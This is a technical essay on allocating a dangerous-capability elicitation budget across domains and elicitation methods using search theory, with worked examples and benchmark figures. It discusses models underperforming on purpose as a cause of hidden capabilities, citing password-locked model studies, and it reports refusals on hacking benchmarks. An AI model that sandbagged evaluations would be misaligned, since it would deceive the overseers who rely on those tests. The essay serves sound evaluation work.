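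On HealthBench, a single run stops improving early, but ten independent runs find many more good answers. An evaluator who saw only the single-run curve would have set the detection rate near zero and moved on. On tasks where the agent works step by step in a computer environment, splitting the budget across several runs helps only when each run is long enough to make progress. On TerminalBench, that took a total of 5 to 10 million tokens. Newer models also gain less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

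The exponential function fits parallel attempts much better than it fits the tokens within a run. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that, for a single task, the number of tokens a successful run needs falls in a fairly narrow range. The task's success curve is therefore S-shaped on a logarithmic scale, staying near zero for a long time and then rising fairly quickly. An exponential rises much more gradually, with a 90% chance of success taking about 22 times as much effort as a 10% chance. If a hundred runs all stop just short of the range, they will find nothing, and anyone using the exponential formula would wrongly take this as strong evidence that the capability is absent.

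An evaluator can avoid most of this problem by treating one adequately long run as the basic attempt and using the human-time estimate to set its length. The exponential then describes how the chance of detection grows with the number of runs.

### Where more budget buys little

Two tasks in the same field can respond to effort very differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) compared attack and defence in cybersecurity, using the same kind of agent for both. The attack tasks were the 39 hacking challenges in Cybench. The defence tasks were 31 questions from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which analysts search a fictional company's logs to reconstruct two intrusions.

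The researchers capped most runs at $2.10 per task, then replayed each finished run and counted only the successes reached before spending passed $0.80. On Cybench, spending beyond $0.80 raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 55.6% to 74.4% and DeepSeek v4 Flash's from 76.1% to 86.3%. On BOTS, it added 2.6 points for Opus and nothing for DeepSeek. When they reran DeepSeek on BOTS with the cap doubled to $4.20, its score went from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference well within the noise.

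Kassianik and colleagues suggest that on Cybench, extra money pays for more exploration and more chances to recover from a false start. On BOTS, it often pays for more log searches after the agent has missed the crucial field. In search theory terms, later attempts still cover new ground on Cybench but not on BOTS.

The contrast is real but does not hold in every case. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points on Cybench, where it solved most challenges on a small budget, and 6.9 on BOTS. The BOTS data are old and public, and Opus got half the points without access to the logs, so some answers probably came from memory. Memorized answers raise the start of the curve, which leaves less room for gains.

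Refusals affected scores more than any budget did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 of its Cybench runs before using any tools. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. Sol scored 87.2% when the researchers reran it after OpenAI verified their account. Other things may have changed between the runs, since Sol's BOTS score fell over the same period. But the 9.4% is clearly a poor measure of Sol's hacking ability, and a higher spending cap would have done little to correct it.

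### From a success rate to one capability

These curves show the share of many tasks that a model solves, but an evaluator needs to know the chance of finding one particular capability that the model has. METR (2026) points out that a score can mean either the share of tasks completed or the probability of completing a single task. For example, a 40% success rate might mean that the model has a 40% chance of solving each task, in which case repeated attempts will eventually solve them all. It might also mean that the model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case repeated attempts won't help.

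Schaeffer and colleagues explain that although failure falls exponentially on each problem, the average over a mixture of problems often follows a power law, which falls far more slowly. The model solves the easy problems almost at once, and the average then depends on a small number of very hard ones. A team that fits an exponential to the early part of an average curve will therefore overestimate how quickly failures will fall later. A larger budget also brings longer tasks within reach, so a benchmark curve can keep rising after more effort has stopped helping on any given task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against a related confusion in interpreting trends in total computing costs.

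To estimate the cell from the benchmark, an evaluator has to assume that the tasks resemble the hazardous capability in kind and length, and that the model responds to effort on the hazard as it does on the tasks. The second assumption fails if the model refuses one but not the other. The evaluator also has to separate tasks the model could solve with more effort from tasks it can't solve at all.

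The detection function covers only capabilities the model has, while a benchmark success rate also counts tasks that are beyond the model. Suppose a model solves 30% of the tasks with one unit of effort, 45% with two and 52.5% with three, and the success rate is approaching 60%. If the other 40% of tasks are beyond the model, the detection function is the success rate divided by 0.6, which gives 50%, 75% and 87.5%, an exponential with a rate of 0.69 per unit of effort. An evaluator who used the raw success rates would count the missing 40% twice, once in p and once in the detection function.

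Finding the ceiling is the hard part. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) interprets a curve that flattens below 100% as a sign that more budget will not recover the remaining tasks. This is reasonable if the model and tools stay the same, but the HealthBench results show that spending the budget differently can raise the ceiling.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

Even a careful estimate of *a* may be off by a factor of two or three. Using the average and ignoring this uncertainty makes the search look more thorough than it is.

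A convenient way to express the uncertainty is a gamma distribution, which covers all positive values and has two parameters, a shape k and a rate b. Its mean is k/b. Averaging the exponential function over this distribution gives

d(z) = 1 − (1 + z/b)^(−k)

With k = b = 1, the average rate is 1. The table compares this with a rate that is known to be 1.

| Effort units | Detection if the rate is known | Detection if the rate is uncertain |
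|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 60% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Uncertainty about the rate hardly matters early in a search but matters a great deal later. A high rate helps little, because the search would have succeeded anyway, but a low rate can prolong it almost indefinitely. Failure is also evidence that the rate is lower than expected. After 1.5 units without success, an evaluator who still assumes the capability is there should cut the expected rate from 1 to 0.4.

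This uncertainty makes a failed search less reassuring. With a prior of 30%, 1.5 units of fruitless effort would lower the probability to about 9% if the rate were known, but only to about 15% if it were this uncertain.

The formula also helps to reconcile the exponential with AISI's logarithmic curves. With k = 1, detection is 33% at half of b, 50% at b and 67% at twice b, so each doubling adds about 17 points in the middle of the range. Averaging over many tasks with different rates produces the same shape as averaging over one evaluator's beliefs about a single rate. (For tokens within a run, the explanation is closer to the one from Jorgensen and colleagues, with many S-shaped curves rising at different budgets.)

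Search theorists have worked on this problem. *Optimal Search with Uncertain Sweep Width* (Richardson and Belkin, 1972) modeled a sensor's fixed but unknown sweep width with a gamma distribution, and derived the best search plan and updated beliefs about the target's location and the sensor. Richardson and Belkin said that more uncertainty about the width makes the search spread more slowly from the likeliest area. A 1975 correction, *On the Rate of Expansion of Gamma Search Plans*, showed that this holds only after the search has been unsuccessful for some time. Before that, uncertainty makes it spread faster.

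When a search uses the same sensor everywhere, a failure in one place lowers the estimate of how well the sensor performs elsewhere. Likewise, when a team uses a single elicitation method across all its cells, a failure in one cell lowers the estimate for the others. If each cell has its own unrelated rate, a failure in biology gives no information about the rate in cyber.

The gamma distribution has one flaw for this purpose, which is that it never quite gives up. Every possible rate is above zero, so enough effort always succeeds. A model that refuses everything has a rate of zero for ordinary prompting, just as the dead beacons on Flight 447 did for listening. If r is the probability that the method can't work at all, the detection function becomes

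d(z) = (1 − r)[1 − exp(−az)]

With r = 0.3, no amount of effort gets detection above 70%. Only a method that removes the cause of hiding can do that.

### Running a pilot

A small pilot can replace some of this guesswork. The first step is to convert all costs into effort units, and METR suggests using dollars to compare what people and agents spend. If an expert hour costs $150 (an invented figure), one effort unit of 100 hours is worth $15,000, which would buy 1,500 runs at AISI's average of $10 per run. But if an expert also spends half an hour reading each transcript, a run costs $85 and the unit buys about 176. Kassianik and colleagues' dollar figures leave out analysts' time and server costs. Calendar time doesn't convert into money, so a team with a release deadline should treat it as a separate limit.

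The pilot tasks should resemble the hazard and take a specialist about as long. Separate runs at each budget are unnecessary. McFadyen and colleagues gave each agent the largest budget and recorded the point at which it first succeeded, which shows how it would have scored under any smaller cap. This works only if the agent doesn't know its budget, since an agent that knows it has $1 left may well behave differently. Kassianik and colleagues kept their agents unaware of the cost limits for their replays.

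Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, treat runs that hit the cap as *censored*, meaning that the answer might have come later and nobody knows whether it would have been right. Looking only at the finished runs would be misleading, because the cap changes which runs finish. Their model estimates separately how quickly correct and incorrect answers arrive, and it predicts the success rate for any budget up to the cap.

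If the rate is constant, the estimate is the number of finds divided by all the effort spent, including effort on tasks that produced nothing. Suppose a pilot has eight tasks with up to three units on each. Five succeed, after 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.5 units, and three run out of budget. The total effort is 7 units on the successes plus 9 on the failures, so the rate a is 5/16, or 0.31. Leaving out the failures would give 5/7, or 0.71. The higher figure would be right only if the model could never have solved the other three tasks, which is still possible after the pilot. It is therefore sensible to calculate the budget with each figure and see whether it changes.

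A gamma distribution can easily account for the remaining uncertainty about the rate. The evaluator adds the number of finds to k and the total effort to b. Starting from k = b = 1, this pilot gives k = 6 and b = 17, an average rate of 0.35. Three units of effort in the cell would then have a 62% chance of finding the capability, compared with 65% if the rate were known to be 0.35.

This calculation assumes that all the tasks share one rate. If the rates vary widely, more pilot data will give a better estimate of the average, but the hazardous capability could still be much harder than average. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate the spread of difficulty from the number of successes and attempts on each problem, and use it to predict success over many more attempts. Their predictions were much more accurate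 than those from the usual method, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart. They also advise giving extra attempts to the hardest problems, because those determine results at large budgets. The method assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't cover a red team that adapts its attack after each failure.

A pilot can use far less compute than a full evaluation. Jorgensen and colleagues needed only 20 runs, capped at 1 million tokens, to tell successive generations of models apart, while their full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, capped at 50 million. But they found it hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model would solve, which is often the purpose of a dangerous capability evaluation.

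The last check is whether the curve is still rising at the end of the budget. McFadyen and colleagues convert the gain from the final doubling of the budget into points per tenfold increase, and call anything under one point weak growth. If success goes from 50% at 25 million tokens to 53% at 50 million, the slope is about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the score is only a lower bound. All ten models they looked at were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens.

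The results from Shi and colleagues show how different these curves can look for three models on the same 615 tasks.

| Cost limit per task | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.4% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| $2 | 8.1% | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| $5 | 14.5% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| $10 | 20.7% | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| No limit | not run | 34.1% | not run |

GPT-5.2-Codex shows diminishing returns but is still improving at $10, so an exponential might fit its results, though the ceiling is still unknown. Opus, which costs more per token, gains more per dollar between $2 and $5 than it does below $2. An exponential can't produce rising returns, which suggest that a run needs some minimum effort before it makes progress. A pilot that stopped at $2 would have ranked Opus last, even though Opus solved more than three times as many tasks as Sonnet without a cost limit.

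Sonnet has levelled off. More time didn't help either, as its score was the same after 90 minutes as after 60. But when the researchers summarized each failed attempt for it and explained what had gone wrong, one fresh try raised its success rate to 15.4%. When a cell's curve goes flat, it is worth putting a little effort into a different method before writing the cell off.

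## Computing the division between domains

A prior probability, a harm weight and a detection function for each cell are enough to calculate the best division of the budget. It often differs from the division that common sense suggests, as a small search at sea shows.

Braga imagines a target in one of four ocean cells, each 30 by 50 miles. The searcher travels at 100 knots, detects anything inside a strip 15 miles wide, and has two hours. The searcher sweeps the area of one cell per hour, so the detection rate is 1 per hour in all four. The prior probabilities that the target is in each cell are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Braga tries six ways of dividing the time, which the table compares with the best possible division.

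| Division of the two hours | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| All in the first cell | 0.346 |
| Evenly over all four cells | 0.394 |
| Evenly over the first three | 0.436 |
| In proportion to the priors, all four | 0.440 |
| Evenly over the first two | 0.443 |
| In proportion to the priors, first three | 0.450 |
| Optimal division | 0.456 |

(Braga rounded along the way, so some of the first six figures are slightly off in the third decimal place.)

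The best of Braga's six trials leaves the fourth cell unsearched, although the target has a 10% chance of being there. Braga concedes that this doesn't look very wise at first sight. Trial and error can't show whether a seventh division would do better.

One way to improve a division is to move a few minutes from one cell to another and see whether the total goes up. Under the even split, each cell gets half an hour. One more minute in the first cell would add four times as much as one more minute in the fourth, because the sensor works equally well in both and the target is four times as likely to be in the first. So some of the fourth cell's minutes should go to the first. Returns diminish, so each minute moved gains less than the one before, until no move raises the total.

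That point comes after about 60, 42 and 18 minutes of searching in the first three cells, and the fourth gets no time. More searching would then add detection probability at a rate of 0.148 per hour in each of the first three cells, but only 0.1 per hour in the unsearched fourth.

### Stone's theorem

The swaps compare *marginal detection rates*. A cell's marginal detection rate is the harm-weighted probability of detection gained per further unit of effort there. After z units of effort in cell j, it is

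q_j(z) = w_j p_j d_j′(z)

where d_j′ is the slope of the detection function.

Stone's theorem, as Hong states it in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, applies to *regular* detection functions. A regular function starts at zero, and its slope is continuous, positive and strictly decreasing, so more effort always helps, but each further hour helps less than the last. The exponential function is regular.

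For such functions, the theorem gives the best plan in terms of a single number, the *cut-off rate* λ. For any λ, the evaluator calculates the effort needed to bring each cell's marginal detection rate down to λ. A cell whose rate starts below λ gets no effort. Lowering λ raises the total effort across all cells, and exactly one λ uses up the budget. The effort levels at that λ are the best division. Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, calls the marginal rate the "attractiveness" of a place and describes the search as gradually lowering the minimum attractiveness that qualifies for effort.

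Search theorists state the theorem without harm weights and with priors that sum to one. Neither difference matters for elicitation, because the derivation treats the product w_j p_j as a single positive number and doesn't use the sum of the priors.

### The derivation

The task is to choose the efforts z_1, z_2 and so on, none of them negative, to maximize the total harm-weighted detection without exceeding a budget of T units. A Lagrange multiplier turns the budget limit into a price. Suppose that every unit of effort costs λ, measured in harm-weighted detections. The evaluator then maximizes detections minus costs:

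L = Σ w_j p_j d_j(z_j) − λ (Σ z_j − T)

Each cell's effort appears in its own separate terms, so the evaluator can solve one cell at a time. In a cell that gets some effort, the slope of L must be zero, since otherwise a little more or a little less effort would be an improvement. This means that

w_j p_j d_j′(z_j) = λ

In a cell that gets no effort, the first hour must not be worth more than it costs:

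w_j p_j d_j′(0) ≤ λ

The equation makes the marginal rates equal across all cells where the team spends effort, and the inequality rules out spending effort on cells whose initial marginal rate is below the cut-off. *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (Patriksson and Strömberg, 2015) gives a more general version with a minimum and maximum effort for each cell.

These conditions only compare a plan with its near neighbours. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, uses an argument in the style of Everett, who introduced this way of using multipliers, to show that no other plan does better. Suppose that a plan maximizes detections minus costs in every cell at some price λ, and that it achieves V* detections with T* units of effort. Any other plan, with V detections and T units, must do no better at that price:

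V* − λT* ≥ V − λT

Rearranging gives V* − V ≥ λ(T* − T). If the other plan uses no more effort, the right-hand side is zero or more, so V cannot exceed V*.

Koopman (1957) published the original solution, which covers exponential detection, in an article based on a chapter of his confidential *Search and Screening*. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended it to other detection functions. The rule can still fail for functions that are not regular, such as when a method finds nothing until a team has done some set-up work.

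### Why the plan survives a budget cut

As the cut-off falls, the effort in each cell either rises or stays at zero. The best division of 100 hours therefore gives no cell more time than the best division of 200 hours does, so a team that gets another 100 hours can reach the new best division by adding to the work it has already done. The team can follow a single schedule that is the best possible wherever it stops, and such a plan is called *uniformly optimal*.

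In Braga's example, the searcher spends the first 17 minutes in the first cell. By then, the first cell is no more promising than the second, so the searcher divides the next 49 minutes evenly between them. The last 54 minutes are divided evenly among the first three cells. If bad weather ends the search after an hour, the searcher has still made the best use of that hour. With extra time, the searcher continues in the same way and first visits the fourth cell after about 3 hours and 11 minutes.

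Hong notes that such a plan also saves as much of the budget as possible, because the search is more likely to end early. Braga shows that the plan has the shortest expected time to detection. Early detection is useful in elicitation too, because it gives the developer longer to work on safeguards before release.

### The formula and the algorithm

With an exponential detection function, 1 − exp(−az), the slope is a exp(−az). Setting the marginal rate equal to the cut-off gives

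w p a exp(−az) = λ

and solving for the effort gives

z = (1/a) ln(w p a / λ)

as long as w p a is above λ. Otherwise z is zero. The product w p a is the cell's starting rate, which is what the first moments of effort there would gain.

This leads to a simple procedure:

1. Calculate w p a for every cell and rank the cells from highest to lowest.
2. Set the cut-off at the highest starting rate and lower it. Each cell opens when the cut-off reaches its starting rate.
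3. At each opening, use the formula to work out the total effort so far. Stop before the opening that would take the total over budget.
4. Calculate the exact cut-off from the open cells, using ln λ = [Σ (1/a) ln(w p a) − T] / Σ (1/a), and put it back into the formula.

Another method is to guess the cut-off, check whether the resulting total is over or under budget, and keep halving the range of possible values. Hu, Kou and Yuan (2024), in *New Lagrangian dual algorithms for solving the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, trace this method back to a 1958 paper by Charnes and Cooper. An evaluator with four domains can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Patriksson and Strömberg ran their algorithms on problems with up to 30 million variables and found that the running time grew only in proportion to the size.

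### Six hundred hours across four domains

Suppose a team has 600 expert hours, or six effort units, to divide among cyber, biology, AI research and persuasion. Each domain stands for one well-defined cell, such as the ability to automate attacks on reasonably defended networks. The inputs are invented because developers' figures are hard to find. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* credits NVIDIA with ranking its hazards by severity and likelihood, but asks the company to publish and justify the scores.

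| Domain | Prior p | Weight w | Rate a per 100 hours | Starting rate w p a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Biology | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| AI research | 0.3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Persuasion | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Cyber has the highest starting marginal rate, so the team begins there. Bringing that rate down to 0.30, biology's starting rate, takes ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 units, or 51 hours. The team then works on both domains until their marginal rates reach 0.15, which takes another 208 hours. Biology gets two-thirds of those hours because its detection rate is half of cyber's, so lowering its marginal rate by the same proportion takes twice as long.

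AI research opens after 259 hours. Persuasion would open only when the cut-off reached 0.05, after 1,028 hours, so the last 341 hours go to the other three domains. The exact cut-off comes from

ln λ = [ln 0.5 + 2 ln 0.3 + 4 ln 0.15 − 6] / 7 = −2.384

which makes λ equal to 0.092 per 100 hours. Biology, for instance, gets (1/0.5) ln(0.3/0.092) = 2.36 units.

| Domain | Hours | Chance of finding the capability if present | Probability that it is present if the search finds nothing |
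|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 169 | 82% | 16% |
| Biology | 236 | 69% | 7% |
| AI research | 195 | 39% | 21% |
| Persuasion | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The expected harm-weighted detection is 1.055. A perfect search would score 1.8, because that is the sum of w p over the four domains.

The last column matters when the team reports its results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, especially when red teams have limited access or resources. Here, AI research would remain more worrying than cyber even after 195 hours without a finding, and the persuasion estimate would not have changed. The team should say that it didn't test persuasion, so that nobody takes the lack of findings as evidence of low risk.

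### How much better is it?

Splitting the hours equally between domains would score 0.945. The optimal division is about 12% better, and an equal split would need about 726 hours to match it. The extra 126 hours are roughly three weeks of one expert's time. Dividing the hours optimally would reach 0.945 after 490 hours.

Other simple rules give quite different results with the same 600 hours.

| Rule | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Persuasion | Harm-weighted detection |
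|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the likeliest domain | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.499 |
| Everything on the most harmful domain | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0.570 |
| In proportion to p | 273 | 109 | 164 | 55 | 0.945 |
| Equal hours | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 0.945 |
| Equal remaining danger | 70 | 177 | 353 | 0 | 0.956 |
| In proportion to w p | 167 | 200 | 200 | 33 | 1.036 |
| Equal hours, without persuasion | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.048 |
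| Optimal division | 169 | 236 | 195 | 0 | 1.055 |

(Hours are rounded.)

Most of the gain comes from leaving out persuasion. After 150 hours in each domain, another hour on biology is worth six times as much as another hour on persuasion. Once the team has moved the persuasion hours, adjusting the split among the other three domains adds less than 1%, so the choice between 220 and 240 hours for biology isn't worth a week of argument.

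The division with 200 hours in each of three domains is also the best division in whole blocks of 100 hours. A team can find it by giving each block in turn to the domain where it would add the most. The blocks go, in order, to cyber, biology, biology, AI research, cyber and AI research. According to Richardson, Kadane proved in 1968 that optimal plans exist for searches of this kind, made up of separate looks, when each further look in a cell adds less than the one before.

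Always working where the most harm-weighted probability remains produces the "equal remaining danger" division, which also minimizes the worst miss. In the running example, this division is only slightly better than an even split. It puts 353 hours into AI research, where the danger remains large mainly because an hour of work finds so little. In Braga's example, the equivalent rule, always searching where the target is currently most likely to be, gives the optimal plan because all four cells have the same detection rate.

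### Neither the likeliest nor the most harmful

Cyber is the capability most likely to be present, but it gets the fewest hours of the three domains in use. If it is present, the team has an 82% chance of finding it within 169 hours, and further hours would add little to that chance.

Biology has the highest harm weight, but it gets the most hours only when the total budget is between about 204 and 744 hours. With a smaller budget, cyber gets the most. With a larger one, AI research does, because its slower search still produces new results when the easier searches produce few.

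The division also depends on the detection rate. If biology's detection rate doubled to 1.0, its hours would fall from 236 to 195, since the team would need less time to search it well. If its detection rate fell to 0.05, its starting rate would be 0.03 and it would get no hours, despite having three times cyber's harm weight. The team would be right to work elsewhere if its only option were to repeat a method that rarely succeeds, but it would also have a strong reason to look for a better one.

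These opposite effects arise because a appears twice in the formula. A higher a raises the starting rate w p a, which increases the effort the cell gets, but it also lowers 1/a, which reduces the effort the cell needs. For a given cut-off, a cell gets the most effort when its starting rate is about 2.7 times the cut-off. Cells that are much slower to search are not worth the effort, and cells that are much faster need less of it.

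Hong isolates the effect of the detection rate with an example of two cells that have equal priors but rates of 1 and 2. The second cell gets all the effort at first. As the budget grows, the first cell gets two units for every one that goes to the second, and overtakes it at a total of about 1.4 units. It can therefore be right to start with what is easy to find and, if the budget is large enough, to spend the most on what is hard to find.

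### When the inputs are uncertain

Uncertainty about a prior does not affect this calculation. Expected detection is proportional to p, so an evaluator who thinks the persuasion prior is equally likely to be 5% or 15% should use 10%. An error in that average could change the division, because persuasion would get hours if its prior were above about 18%, or if its weight rose from 1 to more than 1.84.

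Uncertainty about a detection rate does make a difference, but in this example it changes the division surprisingly little. Suppose that every rate in the table is only an average, with the gamma distribution from the pilot calculations and a shape parameter of 1. The uncertainties are unrelated across domains. The marginal rate in a cell then becomes w p a / (1 + az)², and setting it equal to the cut-off gives

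z = (1/a) [√(w p a / λ) − 1]

The starting rates are the same as before, so the domains start receiving hours in the same order. Cyber gets 174 hours, biology 225, AI research 201 and persuasion none. But the expected harm-weighted detection falls from 1.055 to 0.836.

To account for the chance r that a method can't work at all, the evaluator multiplies the starting rate by 1 − r and uses the original formula. If there were a 50% chance that refusals block all the biology work, biology's starting rate would fall from 0.30 to 0.15.

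### What another 100 hours is worth

The cut-off shows how much a larger budget would help. At 600 hours, further effort in any of the three open domains raises harm-weighted detection at a rate of 0.092 per 100 hours. This is equivalent to a 9% chance of finding a capability with a weight of 1, or a 3% chance of finding one with biology's weight of 3.

The rate falls as the team works, so an extra 100 hours would add slightly less, 0.086, and cutting 100 hours would subtract slightly more, 0.099. At the pilot's invented price of $15,000 per 100 hours, extending the budget makes sense if a guaranteed find of weight 1 is worth more than about $175,000 to whoever is paying. Few developers will have such a figure ready, but a developer that turns down the extra hours is implicitly valuing the find at less than about $175,000, and it may not be comfortable doing so.

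The team can also use the cut-off to quickly test proposals for new domains. If a colleague suggests adding a fifth domain, the team can estimate its w p a and compare it with 0.092. If the estimate is higher, the domain should get some hours and the team has to recalculate the division. If it is lower, the domain should get none.

Expert hours are not always interchangeable, and the cut-off can show where a shortage matters. Suppose the team's biologists are available for only 150 hours. Patriksson and Strömberg's conditions allow for this kind of limit. Biology gets its maximum, and the usual rule divides the other 450 hours, giving 186 to cyber and 264 to AI research. The total falls to 1.029. The marginal rate is then 0.142 per 100 hours in biology and 0.078 in the other two domains. An extra hour from a biologist would be worth about 1.8 times as much as an extra hour from anyone else,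 so the team could justify paying much more for it.

A minimum can also lower the total number of expected detections. If the developer has promised to test persuasion and the team must spend at least 50 hours on it, the total again falls to about 1.029, a loss of around 2.4%. In return, the team gets a 22% chance of finding a persuasion capability if the model has one. The loss is modest if the team has any doubts about its prior.

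### The order of work

If the budget is cut, the result depends on the order in which the team has spent its hours, as well as on the division it planned. Suppose two teams plan to spend 169, 236 and 195 hours on cyber, biology and AI research, but the release date is moved earlier and each has only 300 hours. The first team follows the schedule, spending 51 hours on cyber, then 208 hours split one to two between cyber and biology, then the rest split one to two to four among cyber, biology and AI research. It reaches a harm-weighted detection of 0.71. The second team finishes AI research before starting on biology and never gets to cyber. It reaches 0.48, which is less than the 0.59 it would have reached with an even split.

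Nobody can switch between domains every few minutes, but blocks of a few days in roughly the right proportions give most of the protection that constant switching would. A team of specialists will also work on several domains at once. The main mistake would be to leave the most productive hours until the end.

All of these plans are fixed in advance. If the team finds the cyber capability on the first afternoon, the plan still assigns 169 hours to cyber, although a real team would use the remaining hours elsewhere. A team that is free to change its plan can also keep it, so if the inputs are right and the team plans well, it should expect at least 1.055.

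## Dividing effort between prompting, agent tools and fine-tuning

The four-domain calculation used a single detection rate for each domain, as though the team had only one way to search it. Usually there are several, so the team has to divide its hours between methods as well as domains. In the simplest version of the theory, the team should use only one method in each domain, but this result depends on an assumption that is often false for AI models.

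### The case for a single method

Suppose that method m finds a capability that is present at rate a_m, and that the team spends z_m units of effort on it. If the methods search independently, the chance that they all miss is the product of the chances that each one misses:

exp(−a_1 z_1) × exp(−a_2 z_2) × … = exp(−(a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + …))

The exponents add, so the team should make their sum as large as it can with Z units in total. If the highest rate is a*, the sum can't exceed a* × Z, and it gets there only if every unit goes to a method with that rate. With 3 units and rates of 0.5 and 0.8, an even split finds the capability 86% of the time, and the faster method alone finds it 91% of the time. (If an hour of one method costs more than an hour of another, the rates to compare are rates per dollar.)

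Each failure lowers the value of further work by the same proportion for every method, so the fastest method remains the best choice even as returns diminish. The fastest method can differ between domains, and its rate in each domain goes into the formula for dividing hours between them.

The proof also assumes that effort comes in small amounts. *Optimal discrete search with technological choice* (Kadane, 2015) finds the best policy on a fixed budget when a searcher can use several technologies in each place. *Fast or Slow* (Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin, 2018) studies a searcher who wants to find an object as soon as possible and can search each place quickly or slowly, for example with a dog or a metal detector. It proves that the searcher never needs the fast search if the slow one has at least as high a chance of success per hour.

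The search that gains the most per hour is not always the best choice. Suppose a one-hour search succeeds 30% of the time and a three-hour search succeeds 75% of the time. The one-hour search gains more per hour, but three of them in a row would succeed only 66% of the time. The best choice can depend on what else the searcher could do with the time. This matters less as each attempt takes up a smaller share of the budget.

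### Why a second method helps

The larger problem is that the formula treats each hour's chance of success as independent of earlier failures. If prompting has failed for 200 hours, the most likely explanation may be that it can't reveal this capability at all. Another 100 hours of prompting would then be much less useful than the formula suggests, while fine-tuning might be as useful as before.

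Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) analysed this problem for software bugs in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. A bug that one technique has missed is probably hard to find with that technique, so a second round is less likely to find it than the first was, but it may be easy to find with a different technique. They proved that if two rounds of one technique are as effective as two rounds of another, one round of each is more effective than two rounds of either, unless each bug is exactly as hard to find with one technique as with the other.

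Littlewood and colleagues used data from students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests. In one program, the code readers missed one fault 15% of the time and the testers missed it 94% of the time. For another fault, the code readers' miss rate was 81% and the testers' was 28%. From these miss rates, the researchers calculated that two rounds of code reading would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing 32.9%, and one round of each only 17.9%. Mixing helped less in the other program, where it left 19.9% undetected against 23.5% for two rounds of code reading. Mixing can also be a mistake if one technique is much better than the other.

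### Detection as a sum over causes

Which elicitation method works best depends on why a capability is hidden. A larger budget does little to overcome refusals, for instance, while a new scaffold was enough to reveal GPT-4 Turbo's hacking skills. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or a scaffold.

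An evaluator can build this into the detection function. Let π_c be the probability that cause c is what hides the capability, assuming the model has it, so that the π's sum to one. Let a_mc be the rate at which method m finds a capability that cause c hides. A rate of zero means that the method can't overcome that cause. For a given cause the exponents still add, so the detection function is

d = Σ_c π_c [1 − exp(−Σ_m a_mc z_m)]

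A little more effort on method m raises this at the rate

Σ_c π_c a_mc exp(−Σ_n a_nc z_n)

where n runs over all the methods. The exponential is the chance that the search so far would have missed a capability hidden by cause c. A method is therefore worth using if it works on the causes that the search has not yet dealt with. By the same Lagrange argument as for domains, the best division makes this rate equal for every method in use, and no higher for any method left out. Multiplying it by w p gives the marginal detection rate to compare with other domains.

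### Three units, two methods

Suppose a capability may stay hidden because nobody has found the right instructions, or because training has taught the model to underperform whatever the prompt. These numbers are invented:

| Cause of hiding | Probability | Prompting rate | Fine-tuning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor instructions | 70% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Trained underperformance | 30% | 0 | 0.8 |

At the start, prompting gains 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.70 per unit, and fine-tuning gains 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.52. The team begins with prompting. After x units of it, the two rates are equal when

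0.70 exp(−x) = 0.28 exp(−x) + 0.24

which gives x = ln(0.42/0.24) = 0.56. By then, failure has lowered the probability that poor instructions are to blame from 70% to 57%. From here on the team uses both methods, with 0.4 units of prompting for each unit of fine-tuning, and this keeps the probability at 57% for as long as the search fails. Three units run out at 1.26 of prompting and 1.74 of fine-tuning.

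| Division of 3 units | Chance of finding the capability if present |
|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0.665 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.762 |
| Even split | 0.824 |
| Best division (1.26 and 1.74) | 0.826 |

Averaging each method's rate over the causes gives 0.70 for prompting and 0.52 for fine-tuning, and applying the single-method rule to those averages selects the worst plan in the table. The exact split makes little difference here, but leaving out a method makes the result much worse.

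The conclusion also holds across a fairly wide range of probabilities. With these rates and 3 units, the team should use both methods if it puts the chance of trained underperformance between about 4% and 71%. It should only prompt below that range and only fine-tune above it.

This result can be used when dividing effort between domains, because a cell still has diminishing returns when its effort is always split optimally. If biology had these causes and rates, the cut-off of 0.092 from the four-domain example would give it about 104 hours of prompting and 120 hours of fine-tuning.

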